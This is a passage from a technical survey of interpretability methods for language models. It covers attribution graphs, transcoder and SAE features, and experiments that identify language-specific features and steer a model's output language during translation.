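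The planning features still affected the choice between "a" and "an". Setting them to zero made "an" less likely on prompts that needed it, and multiplying them by five on prompts where the models had failed made "an" much more likely. Both interventions had almost no effect on prompts that needed "a", the more common article. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, so the planning features act partly by changing later features. A graph for the difference between "an" and "a" would have given less credit to features that raise both.

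Attribution graphs, as usually presented, can also omit shared features. Ameisen and colleagues say that their diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those for "this is a math problem". They suggest that future work ignore features active on every prompt in a family. This makes sense for studying how a model adds 36 and 59. But in a family of prompts that all ask for a French word, it would remove the French features along with the features for the instruction to translate.

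### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its routes are hypotheses about the original model. Researchers can test them by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features respond as predicted. CLT features complicate this test because they write to many layers. If a researcher adds a feature's directions at layers 2 and 3, the original MLP in layer 3 may respond to the change in layer 2. The CLT's direction for layer 3 may already include that response, so the test would count it twice.

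Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and fix the outputs at those values. Layers after the range respond normally, but the feature can't have indirect effects within it. In the "DAG" acronym example, the intermediate features that carry most of the effect of "Analytics" are in layer 13 and beyond, so extending the range past layer 13 starts to block this route and shrinks the measured effect. An alternative, *iterative patching*, recalculates the features inside the range and captures the indirect effects, but errors can build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

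These tests are weaker evidence than they may appear. With attention fixed, changing a feature is almost certain to produce the direct effects in the graph, because the graph computes those effects from the same linear weights, so the tests really check only the later steps. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, and they usually reported the layer range with the largest effect, so their interventions support the direction of an effect much better than its size.

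They also ran broader checks on the small model. Over 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence score between the removed feature and the later one. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. These results are good evidence that influence scores identify the features that matter, but they don't show which outputs those features make more likely, because the influence scores and both measures of change ignore signs.

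Another check compared how the original and local replacement models respond to the same disturbance. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models' internal states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement was much worse in later layers, especially in the size of the changes. A route from a French feature to a feature two layers later is therefore more reliable than one that crosses most of the model.

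### Combining graphs from many prompts

A shared feature is active on many prompts, so one would like a description of its effects that doesn't depend on any one of them. Part of each edge is already fixed, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, because only the source's activation depends on the prompt and the connection between two transcoder features doesn't. For a CLT this connection is the *virtual weight*,

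$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

which is the dot product of everything the source writes before the target's layer with the direction that activates the target.

Many large virtual weights have no effect on anything the model does. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap by accident, which is called *interference*. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. A significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

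To remove interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weights by statistics on how often the two features are active together. The *expected residual attribution* is

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

It averages the source's contribution over the data and counts it only where the target is active. Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, they prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, the *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

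$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

With TWERA, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But the formula can greatly favor features that are active often. Suppose a French feature has a virtual weight of 0.1 to a "say 'grand'" feature and an activation of 5 whenever "say 'grand'" is active. A "large" feature has a virtual weight of 0.4 and an activation of 4, but it is active only a quarter of the times that "say 'grand'" is, because "grand" also appears in names and set phrases. If the activation of "say 'grand'" is the same each time, the French feature's TWERA is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and the "large" feature's is $(4 \times 0.25) \times 0.4 = 0.4$. On a prompt that asks for the French word for "big", however, the French feature contributes 0.5 and the "large" feature contributes $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$.

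TWERA also misses suppression. If a French feature always switches off a "say 'big'" feature, the two are never active together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]$ is zero and so is the connection's weight. Single-prompt graphs also miss suppression because they include only active features by default. To test whether French features work partly by suppressing English ones, a researcher can run the same request for both languages and add to the graph any feature that is active in only one of them.

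Finally, virtual weights cover only paths along the residual stream. A feature on the word "French" can affect the last token only through attention, so its virtual weights don't capture that effect.

Restricting the analysis to one task avoids some of these problems. Ameisen and colleagues ran a model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten. Most of the virtual weights among these features were easy to interpret without correcting for interference. For translation, a grid of common words and target languages could serve the same purpose. If the effects came from full graphs, averaging each feature's signed effect on the French–English contrast over this grid would also include the attention paths.

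### No single "during" feature

All this assumes there is a French feature to trace. Ameisen and colleagues tested a similar assumption by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looking for a feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger CLTs tended to be more specialized. This is called *feature splitting*, and it may mean that different features cover different kinds of sentence in which "during" comes next. A smaller CLT would probably have more general features but capture less of the model's computation.

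The test covers one word, but if a concept as narrow as "say 'during'" is split across several features, "write French" probably is too. Suppose a dictionary has twelve French features, six are active on each prompt, and each active feature adds 0.3 to French logits. Together the six add 1.8, which multiplies the odds of French against English by about 6. Removing any one of them changes the odds by a factor of only 1.35, and a different six may be active on the next prompt. Pruning might also remove each feature because it ranks too low individually, even though the group has a large effect.

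Ameisen and colleagues combine related features into *supernodes*. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Treating them as one loses little, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Members of a supernode should generally support one another and have effects of the same sign on later nodes. To compute the edge between two supernodes, the researchers add up the shares of each target feature's input that come from the source features. They then average these totals across the target features, giving more weight to those that get more of their input from outside their own supernode.

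They group the features by hand, because no automatic clustering method they tried was good enough. A researcher who groups features by their labels may combine one that detects French with one that promotes it, and a group built from a single graph will miss features that are active only on other prompts. It is better to check that each feature has a positive signed effect on the French–English contrast over many prompts. Groups also differ in size, so the same change can be stronger for some than for others. In the acronym example, reversing the single "say _A" feature had little effect, but multiplying its activation by −5 changed the output.

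Hanna and colleagues built a language supernode for Gemma-2-2B, a group of 13 Spanish features in layers 17 to 25, using the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph had a separate group for basketball. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual values throughout the text, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed and the sport stayed the same, as expected if the two groups have separate effects. But this is one sampled continuation, and multiplying by −2 is a much stronger intervention than removing the features. It is also unclear whether the features are specific to Spanish, since the group is labeled "Spanish / non-English text".

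### What fixed attention leaves out

The most serious gap in these graphs comes from fixing the attention patterns. An edge can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which the model uses the repeated word "Aunt" to find the right name. Their constrained patching experiments won't reveal this step either, because those also keep attention fixed.

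A feature for "translate this word" might work the same way, by making the last token attend to the word that needs translating. The graph would then attribute the answer's meaning to the "large" feature and little or nothing to the feature that directed attention to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by combining the residual stream at the token doing the attending, $x_q$, with that at the token it might attend to, $x_k$. Both vectors are sums of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

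$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j'\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j'$ are the activations at the two tokens and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. A second calculation divides each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it.

This creates another version of the shared-feature problem. A head turns its scores into attention weights with a softmax, so adding 2 to every token's score leaves the weights unchanged. A feature that raises every token's score by the same amount can therefore contribute a lot to the scores without affecting where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains the scores but not the competition between tokens. As with output logits, the difference between two tokens' scores is a better target for attribution than either score alone.

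On the "Sally" prompt, they found that the relevant heads combine features for the names of aunts and uncles at both tokens. When they suppressed those features at "Sally" only within the attention calculation of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many if they kept the other heads' patterns fixed. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their patterns can change.

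They also studied the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), part of a three-language antonym experiment discussed below. A few heads carry the edges from "small" features to "large" features. Suppressing the "opposite" features at the last token, again only for attention, made "grand" much less likely and led the model to predict "petit" and French words with similar meanings, such as "faible" (weak). The predictions stayed in French, so the "opposite" features affect which French word the model chooses much more than whether it chooses French.

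To keep the number of attention paths manageable in this extension, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. As a result, effects that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear, and their estimated sizes may be accurate only very near the original activations.

### Replications and graphs made of neurons

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode published a joint review of their work with these graphs, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They had reproduced many of the original findings in other models, though mostly small ones with simpler behavior. In GPT-2 and a small Llama model, CLTs accounted for more of the path from prompt to output than per-layer transcoders did, though not dramatically more. In some graphs, uninterpretable error nodes still kept the researchers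 from tracing the important paths.

The review also compares a graph to a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers, and merging graphs from many prompts remains an open problem. Transcoders may make this harder by breaking up regular structures. There is evidence that some models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but the graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. If a model represented languages by position in a common space, a transcoder might similarly split that space into features that look unrelated.

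Some of these difficulties come from the dictionary rather than the model, which is a reason to try building graphs without a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own MLP neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on the subject–verb agreement task where Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than features. Arora and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the earlier work's use of MLP layer outputs, where each coordinate mixes many neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

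A better attribution method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient calculated with attention patterns and other nonlinear parts held constant, much as in the local replacement model. RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in these tests needed ten.

Their target is poorly suited to separating shared effects from specific ones. For questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, they explain the sum of the five highest logits. If the five most likely tokens were all French words, a feature adding 2 to the logit of every French word would contribute 10 to this sum, while one adding 3 to the logit of "grand" alone would contribute 3. The sum therefore gives more weight to features that raise all the candidates, even though those features don't help to choose among them. Contrasts between logits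 would work just as well with neurons as with transcoder features.

On the Dallas question, this method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. They also varied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same kind. On most of these questions, varying the activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron helps produce many different correct answers by favoring capitals over states, but it doesn't determine which capital the model names.

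## Finding language features and testing them on translation

Researchers use the term "language feature" for several different things. Besides detecting French or promoting it, a feature that is active whenever French is involved might start the act of translating. Each role predicts a different result when someone removes or amplifies the feature, but ordinary prompts don't vary them separately. Four kinds of prompt would:

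| Prompt | Feature that detects French input | Feature that sets French output | Feature that starts translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue an English text | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Continue a French text | active | active | inactive |
| Translate French into English | active | inactive | active |
| Translate English into French | inactive | active | active |

The comparison works best at the last token of the prompt, because a feature that detects French also becomes active once the model has written a few French words.

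Most methods for finding candidates compare only ordinary texts in different languages, as in the first two rows, so they can't distinguish detectors from output features. Interventions on translation prompts can distinguish them, but checking whether the model also kept the right words requires a measure of translation quality.

### Comparing activity across languages

Deng and colleagues use the name *monolinguality* for the difference in mean activation by which they picked out language features. For feature $s$ and language $L$, it is

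$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation on text in language $L$ and $K$ is the number of languages, in their case ten. They used 100 sentences from FLORES, a collection that has the same sentences in about 200 languages. Because the subject matter is the same in each language, a feature for medicine has similar means everywhere and a score near zero.

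A feature for a language family can score highly enough to look like a feature for one language. Suppose a Romance feature has a mean activation of 10 on French, Spanish and Portuguese and 0 on the other seven languages. Its French score is $10 - 20/9$, or about 7.8, which ranks it above a purely French feature with a mean of 7. Similarly, in Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature in six of the layers is also one of the top two for Spanish. Reporting the feature's mean on the most closely related language would reveal most of these cases.

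*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared each language only with English, using 1,000 sentence pairs per language. This filter is even weaker, because a feature active on everything except English would count as a French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese feature.

*Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares six languages and uses each feature's median activation over the tokens of a sentence. A feature that responds only to the word "de" can have a fairly high mean activation on French text because the word is common, but its median is zero because it is inactive on most tokens.

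None of these scores can find a feature that the dictionary lacks, and most public dictionaries are trained on mostly English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares matching SAEs trained on English-only and multilingual Wikipedia text. Steering with the multilingual SAEs improved both language accuracy and translation quality in Gemma-2-9B. The gains in Llama-3.1-8B were smaller and mostly in quality.

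### Discarding features that are active on any text

Many features that are active on every French sentence respond to punctuation, spaces or other things that all text contains. Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026), in *LangFIR*, remove them without using text in any other language:

1. Take 100 sentences in the target language, and for each one draw a random sequence of about as many tokens from the vocabulary.
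2. Average the residual stream over each sentence or sequence, and encode the average with the SAE.
3. Keep the features that are active on at least a share $\tau$ of the sentences.
4. Discard those that are also active on at least a share $\tau$ of the random sequences.

With $\tau = 1$, fewer than five features per language remained in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Without the filtering in step 4, steering with the resulting features produced output in the right language about 18 times less often, even after Wong and colleagues retuned the settings.

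Random tokens don't form sentences, so a feature that responds to well-formed prose in any language could pass the filter. The top features don't seem to have this problem, since each was strongly active on its own language and almost inactive on the others. But that check covered only English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, so it didn't test whether the Portuguese feature is also active on a related language such as Spanish, or the Polish one on Czech.

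For English, the method finds few features, the top one is barely active, and removing them has almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with its general concepts. The filter may also contribute, because random sequences drawn from a vocabulary with many English tokens would activate English features. But a transcoder study described below used no such filter and also found fewer features that are active on most text in English than in other languages, which favors the first explanation.

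### Removing a language's features

Deng and colleagues used directional ablation to remove each language's top two features in one layer at a time. In all three models they tested (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B), this raised the loss much more on text in that language than on text in the others. The increase varied considerably between layers. Wong and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, using the features LangFIR had found and 100 new sentences per language. Removing the Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese features raised the loss on that language and had little effect on the others.

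This is good evidence that the features matter to one specific language. It doesn't show what they do, because the model was both reading and predicting that language. Removing French features could have made the model expect English words, choose worse French words or understand the French text less well. Splitting each word's log-probability into the log-probability that the next word is French and the log-probability of the word given that it is French would separate the first possibility from the other two. Removing the features while the model translates French into English would test whether they help it understand French.

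Deng and colleagues also removed French features from Gemma 2 2B separately and together. In some layers, removing the top two together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. They conclude that a language's features work synergistically.

The shape of the loss function could produce the same pattern. Suppose French leads English by 4 in log-odds, and two French features each supply 2 of those 4, with no interaction between them. The part of the loss that comes from choosing the language is $-\log P(F)$, where $P(F)$ is the total probability of French:

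| Features removed | French lead | $-\log P(F)$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.018 | |
| Either one | 2 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| Both | 0 | 0.693 | 0.675 |

The joint increase is three times the sum of the separate increases, although the two contributions to the lead are additive. The French features had almost no effect on Japanese text, so such curvature had little to magnify. Their effects on Spanish text were large in some layers, including those where one of the two French features is also a top Spanish feature. But that feature probably caused most of the damage alone, in which case the joint effect would be close to the sum anyway.

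So the experiment supports removing a language's features together, but it doesn't show that later layers combine them in some special way. Repeating the test with the difference between French and English logits would help settle that.

### Language features as detectors

Deng and colleagues also used language features to decide which tokens to steer. They made a steering vector without the SAE, by subtracting the model's mean activation on one language from its mean activation on another. Adding this vector to every token can damage text in unrelated languages, so they added it only where the top two features of the original language were active.

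In one test, the model read text in one language and had to continue in another. Ordinary steering had worked better in one layer than in several, and Deng and colleagues compared this single-layer version with their gated method, applied to three layers. The gated method had a higher success rate in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and a lower loss on other languages in 25. In Gemma 2 2B, success rose from 92.6% to 96.7% for French but fell from 84.7% to 71.9% for Chinese.

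The features act only as detectors here: they determine where to add the vector, and the vector changes the output. The results therefore support the first role in the table, but don't show that the features themselves can produce a language. The test also requires only that a classifier recognize the language, so a fluent but irrelevant continuation would count as a success.

### Steering the output language with one feature

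Chou and colleagues picked the three features in each layer of Gemma-2-9B whose activation differed most between English and the target language. They then raised one of these features by that difference while the model continued 500 English prompts such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model to write in the target language.

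The table shows the share of outputs in the target language and their similarity in meaning to the English prompt, measured with LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder.

| Target language | Accuracy, steering | Accuracy, prompting | Similarity, steering | Similarity, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 |
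| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 |

Outputs in the wrong language received a similarity of zero, so the similarity columns partly repeat the accuracy columns. Dividing similarity by accuracy gives the average for outputs in the right language, which is between 0.46 and 0.52 for steering and between 0.74 and 0.78 for prompting. Among these outputs, the prompted ones were closer in meaning to the prompt than the steered ones. Some of that gap may come from prompted models restating the prompt in the new language before continuing. Two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.456, so the steered text seems to have stayed roughly on topic.

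These results show that one feature can set the output language, although reporting the best of three features somewhat inflates the accuracies. They can't show that the model kept the right word, because an open-ended continuation has no single right word.

The features also appear to have more than one role. In layer 29, a single attention head contributed more than any other to each of the four language features, mainly when the input was in that feature's language. A French feature can therefore be active because the input is French, and amplifying it can also make the output French.

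### Steering compared with prompting on translation

Zwirner and colleagues used a task with known answers, asking the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one. The prompt supplies the task and the meaning, so the feature has to supply only the language. They added the direction of one feature to the residual stream and tested German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese with 100 sentences each. Their baselines were a prompt that named the language and an earlier method that changes individual neurons associated with that language.

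BLEU measures how many word sequences an output shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are averages over the five languages:

| Model | Accuracy, prompting | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, SAE feature | BLEU, prompting | BLEU, neurons | BLEU, SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.4% | 5.2% | 95.8% | 30.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 25.0% | 91.4% | 34.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
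| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 45.0% | 90.6% | 30.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

Across all models and languages, the SAE features had a language accuracy of just over 92%, compared with about 97% for prompting and 25% for neurons. The SAE figure is again somewhat optimistic because it uses the best feature from a pool of the top three in each layer, which is 78 candidates for the smallest model.

Steering scored far lower than prompting on BLEU. Zwirner and colleagues explain that the steered models usually translated the sentence correctly but then kept writing. The extra text could account for most of the gap. They scored the first 128 tokens, so if a correct translation takes 40 of them and unrelated text fills the rest, less than a third of the output can match the reference. That would reduce a score of 36 to about 11. Cutting each output at the end of the translation and rescoring it would show how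 much of the gap comes from the extra text.

The sample outputs suggest that the translations themselves were also worse. One German output gets most of the content words right but reads like a word-for-word translation from English. It begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", which copies the word order of "On Monday, scientists". A German writer would begin "Am Montag" and put the verb next.

The results were quite different for answering questions. Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an English passage and question and wanted the answer in another language. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct. There were 100 questions per language:

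| Language | Method | In target language | Correct, of answers in target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompting | 36% | 75% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 71% |
| German | Both | 84% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 62% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 55% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 65% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 58% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 57% |

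Combining the two methods gave much better control of the language, and correctness stayed about the same. The correctness results are better evidence than the translation scores that the meaning is preserved, because extra text after a correct answer doesn't necessarily make it wrong. The comparison between methods is rough because only 20 prompted answers were in Chinese, and the questions the model answered in the right language may have been easier or harder than the rest.

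### Where language accuracy and translation quality diverge

Wong and colleagues steered with the features they had found using LangFIR, on nearly the same translation task, with twelve target languages and three collections of sentences. Their main measure is language accuracy multiplied by BLEU, which they calculated only on outputs in the right language. DiffMean, which subtracts mean activations without an SAE, was the strongest competing method in two of the three models.

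| Model | LangFIR | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.5 | 15.3 (DiffMean) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.6 | 23.9 (DiffMean) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4 | 22.7 (a linear classifier) |

The margins are small except in Gemma 3 4B, but LangFIR needed text in only one language, while the competing methods in the table needed parallel sentences. It failed on two languages in Llama, scoring 4.5 for Vietnamese and 2.7 for Dutch, where DiffMean scored 19.7 and 23.7. Wong and colleagues had tuned the layer and strength on four other languages, which may partly explain these failures.

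A product of accuracy and BLEU can hide which of the two was low, since 90% accuracy with a BLEU of 20 scores the same as 60% accuracy with a BLEU of 30. Wong and colleagues also reported the two measures individually, in separate runs on FLORES. For the three models, in the order of the table, accuracy was 63%, 70% and 75%, and BLEU was 15.8, 25.7 and 23.1. So when steering produced the right language, it usually also preserved much of the sentence.

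They also varied the steering strength and layer. At high strengths in Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU fell sharply while language accuracy stayed fairly high, because the model wrote incoherent text in the right language. Accuracy was best when they steered in early to middle layers, while BLEU was best in middle to late ones. Researchers who measured only language accuracy would therefore tend to choose a strength that is too high and a layer that is too early.

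*Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes a way to choose the layer without trying them all. It calculates a vector for each language by subtracting the mean activations for the other languages. The correlations between these vectors form a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

measures how much the languages have in common. The quantity $1 - f$ measures how distinct they are, and the rule selects layers where the two are equal. With 21 languages and the same correlation between every pair, this would happen at a correlation of 0.475. The reasoning is that steering needs a layer where the languages are distinct enough to change one for another but still share enough structure to preserve the content.

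The same work also gives the instruction to translate in one language, such as German, and applies a steering vector for another, such as Spanish. The evaluation then compares the output with a Spanish reference translation. Success can't come from strengthening a language that the prompt already favors.

### Starting the translation

In all these steering experiments, the prompt sets the task. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for features that make the model translate. They gave Gemma-2-2B-IT 98 English sentences to translate into Chinese and checked three positions in each prompt: the last token of the source text, the name of the target language, and the last token of the prompt. They kept as candidates the 1,004 features that were active at one or more of these positions in at least 60% of the prompts.

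They then tried to select candidates with consistent effects. For each feature $j$, they set the activation to a high value $\alpha$, decoded, and subtracted the normal reconstruction to get an "influence vector". As with ablation, changing one activation adds a multiple of the feature's fixed direction. After they scale this vector to length 1, it is the same on every prompt, although they describe it as dependent on context. This holds as long as $\alpha$ is larger than the feature's normal activation. Their consistency score is the share of the variation among the candidates' vectors that lies along a single direction, found by principal component analysis (PCA). A high score shows that several features add nearly the same vector, but not that any of them has the same effect on the output across prompts. Testing that requires comparing changes in the logits, as Hoang and colleagues did.

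The filter left 45 features. Neither step compares translation with other tasks, so a feature that is active on any instruction, or on any text, could pass both. The interventions provide the evidence that these features start translation.

Wu and colleagues measured quality with COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations. They also counted hallucinations, which included outputs in the wrong language, empty outputs and refusals to translate. Removing the high-consistency features in the model's last layer raised the hallucination rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points and lowered the COMET score by 8.5. Removing low-consistency features had little effect. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because removing nearly parallel features makes a larger edit.

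Amplifying single features gave clearer results. Wu and colleagues found one feature in layer 12 using only English-to-Chinese prompts, then doubled its activation on four target languages:

| Target language | COMET before | COMET after | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.6 | 78.0 | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 44.8 | 47.6 | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 54.4 | 55.6 | 29.5% | 16.4% |
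| Arabic | 40.5 | 42.0 | 42.5% | 29.5% |

A Chinese output feature wouldn't be expected to help with Russian and Arabic, so this feature probably does something more general. It also made the model write introductory phrases such as "Translation:" more often, raising their rate from 46.4% to 77.1% for Arabic. Some of these phrases name the target language, as in "Chinese (Simplified):", so the feature may also indirectly help the model choose the language by making it write the language's name first.

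The rise in COMET scores may come entirely from fewer hallucinations, so it doesn't show that the feature improves word choice. For Chinese, about 9% of outputs stopped being hallucinations, and the average COMET score rose by 4.4. A gain of 50 points on each of those outputs would explain the whole increase. The other languages had even smaller COMET gains for each hallucination avoided. Comparing scores on only the sentences that the model already translated without help would show whether the feature does more than prevent hallucinations.

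Wu and colleagues also used the features' activation to choose training data. They fine-tuned the model on 20,000 good translations whose prompts activated the features least. The hallucination rate fell to 0.9%, compared with 2.1% when they chose examples only by quality, while the COMET score was almost the same. Features from the small Gemma model also helped to choose data for a larger Gemma model, but gave no advantage for a Llama model.

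### Language features in a cross-layer transcoder

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. The main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, using equal amounts of text in each language, and also examined Llama-3.2-1B.

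To measure how specific a feature is, they count the sequences in each language that activate it. If $p_l$ is the share of these sequences in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

divided by $\log 5$, so that it runs from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for one equally active in all five. A feature active equally often in French and German scores 0.43. Unlike monolinguality, this score ignores the strength of the activation, so a feature that is strong in French and faint elsewhere can look multilingual. Harrasse and colleagues partly correct for this by also computing the score on each feature's 100 most strongly activating sequences.

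In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were the most multilingual, while those in the early and late layers were more language-specific. This was also true of a model trained on no English. In the late layers, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in their language. In the attribution graphs, much of their input came from early features and from the tokens themselves. These late features could therefore carry information about the text's language to the output.

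To test this, Harrasse and colleagues turned off the late features for one language and added those for another, using activations from a translation of the same prompt. Tokens in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, so these features do affect the output language. But the model usually predicted the right word only after the researchers changed more features or tried several strengths. The prompts asked the model to continue a text in the same language, for example by naming the fourth season, so the experiment doesn't show how the features behave when a prompt in one language asks for an answer in another.

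### Whole activations succeed where selected features fail

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, changed a model's output language in a way that SAE features couldn't reproduce. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Then they copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one. In Gemma 3 4B, copying it at the layer where the switch to English first occurs made 76% to 97% of the outputs English. Copying the average activation from many successful prompts also worked, so the activation didn't need to contain the meaning of the particular sentence.

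They tried to get the same result with features from Google's SAEs for the model. For each layer, they selected three to seven features and checked them by hand against their top activating examples. They removed the features of the original language, added the English ones, or did both. At most 5% of the outputs were in English, no more than without intervention, and quadrupling the intervention's strength didn't help.

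Qian and Scherrer also measured how much of the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of prompt lies in the space spanned by the top 50 features. The share was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17, so the features captured the least of the difference at the layers where the switch to English occurs.

Several things could explain why this attempt failed when the steering experiments succeeded. The steering studies targeted languages other than English, and English seems to have unusually few features of its own. Wong and colleagues also edited the activation at every step of generation, while Qian and Scherrer edited one vector at the end of the prompt. Finally, top activating examples are a poor guide to how a feature affects the output, so the hand-checked features may have been mostly detectors.

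The pattern was reversed for closely related languages. In layers 24 and 25, the top 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish prompts, and between Ukrainian and Russian prompts. But even copying the whole activation changed the output language only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% with no intervention. The features clearly distinguish the languages at a position where the model no longer seems to use that information to set the output language. A feature could therefore have a high monolinguality score but almost no control over the output.

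Replacing activations gave similar results in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the feature results for these two models are hard to interpret because their SAEs reconstruct the activations poorly. Reconstruction scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama, compared with at least 0.90 for Gemma.

Qian and Scherrer also compared shared features with sentence-specific ones, using six pairs of translation directions in which the successful direction was into English. They called a feature shared if it was active on at least 90% of the successful prompts. Before copying the activation, they subtracted the contributions of all other active features. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, this produced at least as many English outputs as copying the full activation. The outputs also scored 4.6 points higher against the English reference on chrF++, which compares short sequences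 of characters and words. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen active features produced fewer English outputs in all six pairs.

One layer later, at layer 17, removing the sentence-specific features now lowered chrF++ by 3.6 points, and by layer 28 the loss was 18.5, so from layer 17 onwards these features help preserve the sentence's meaning. The model still chooses English without them, so that choice must depend on what remained in the copied activation. That includes the shared features, but also the SAE's reconstruction error, which the subtraction left in place.

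## Changing the output language while keeping the meaning

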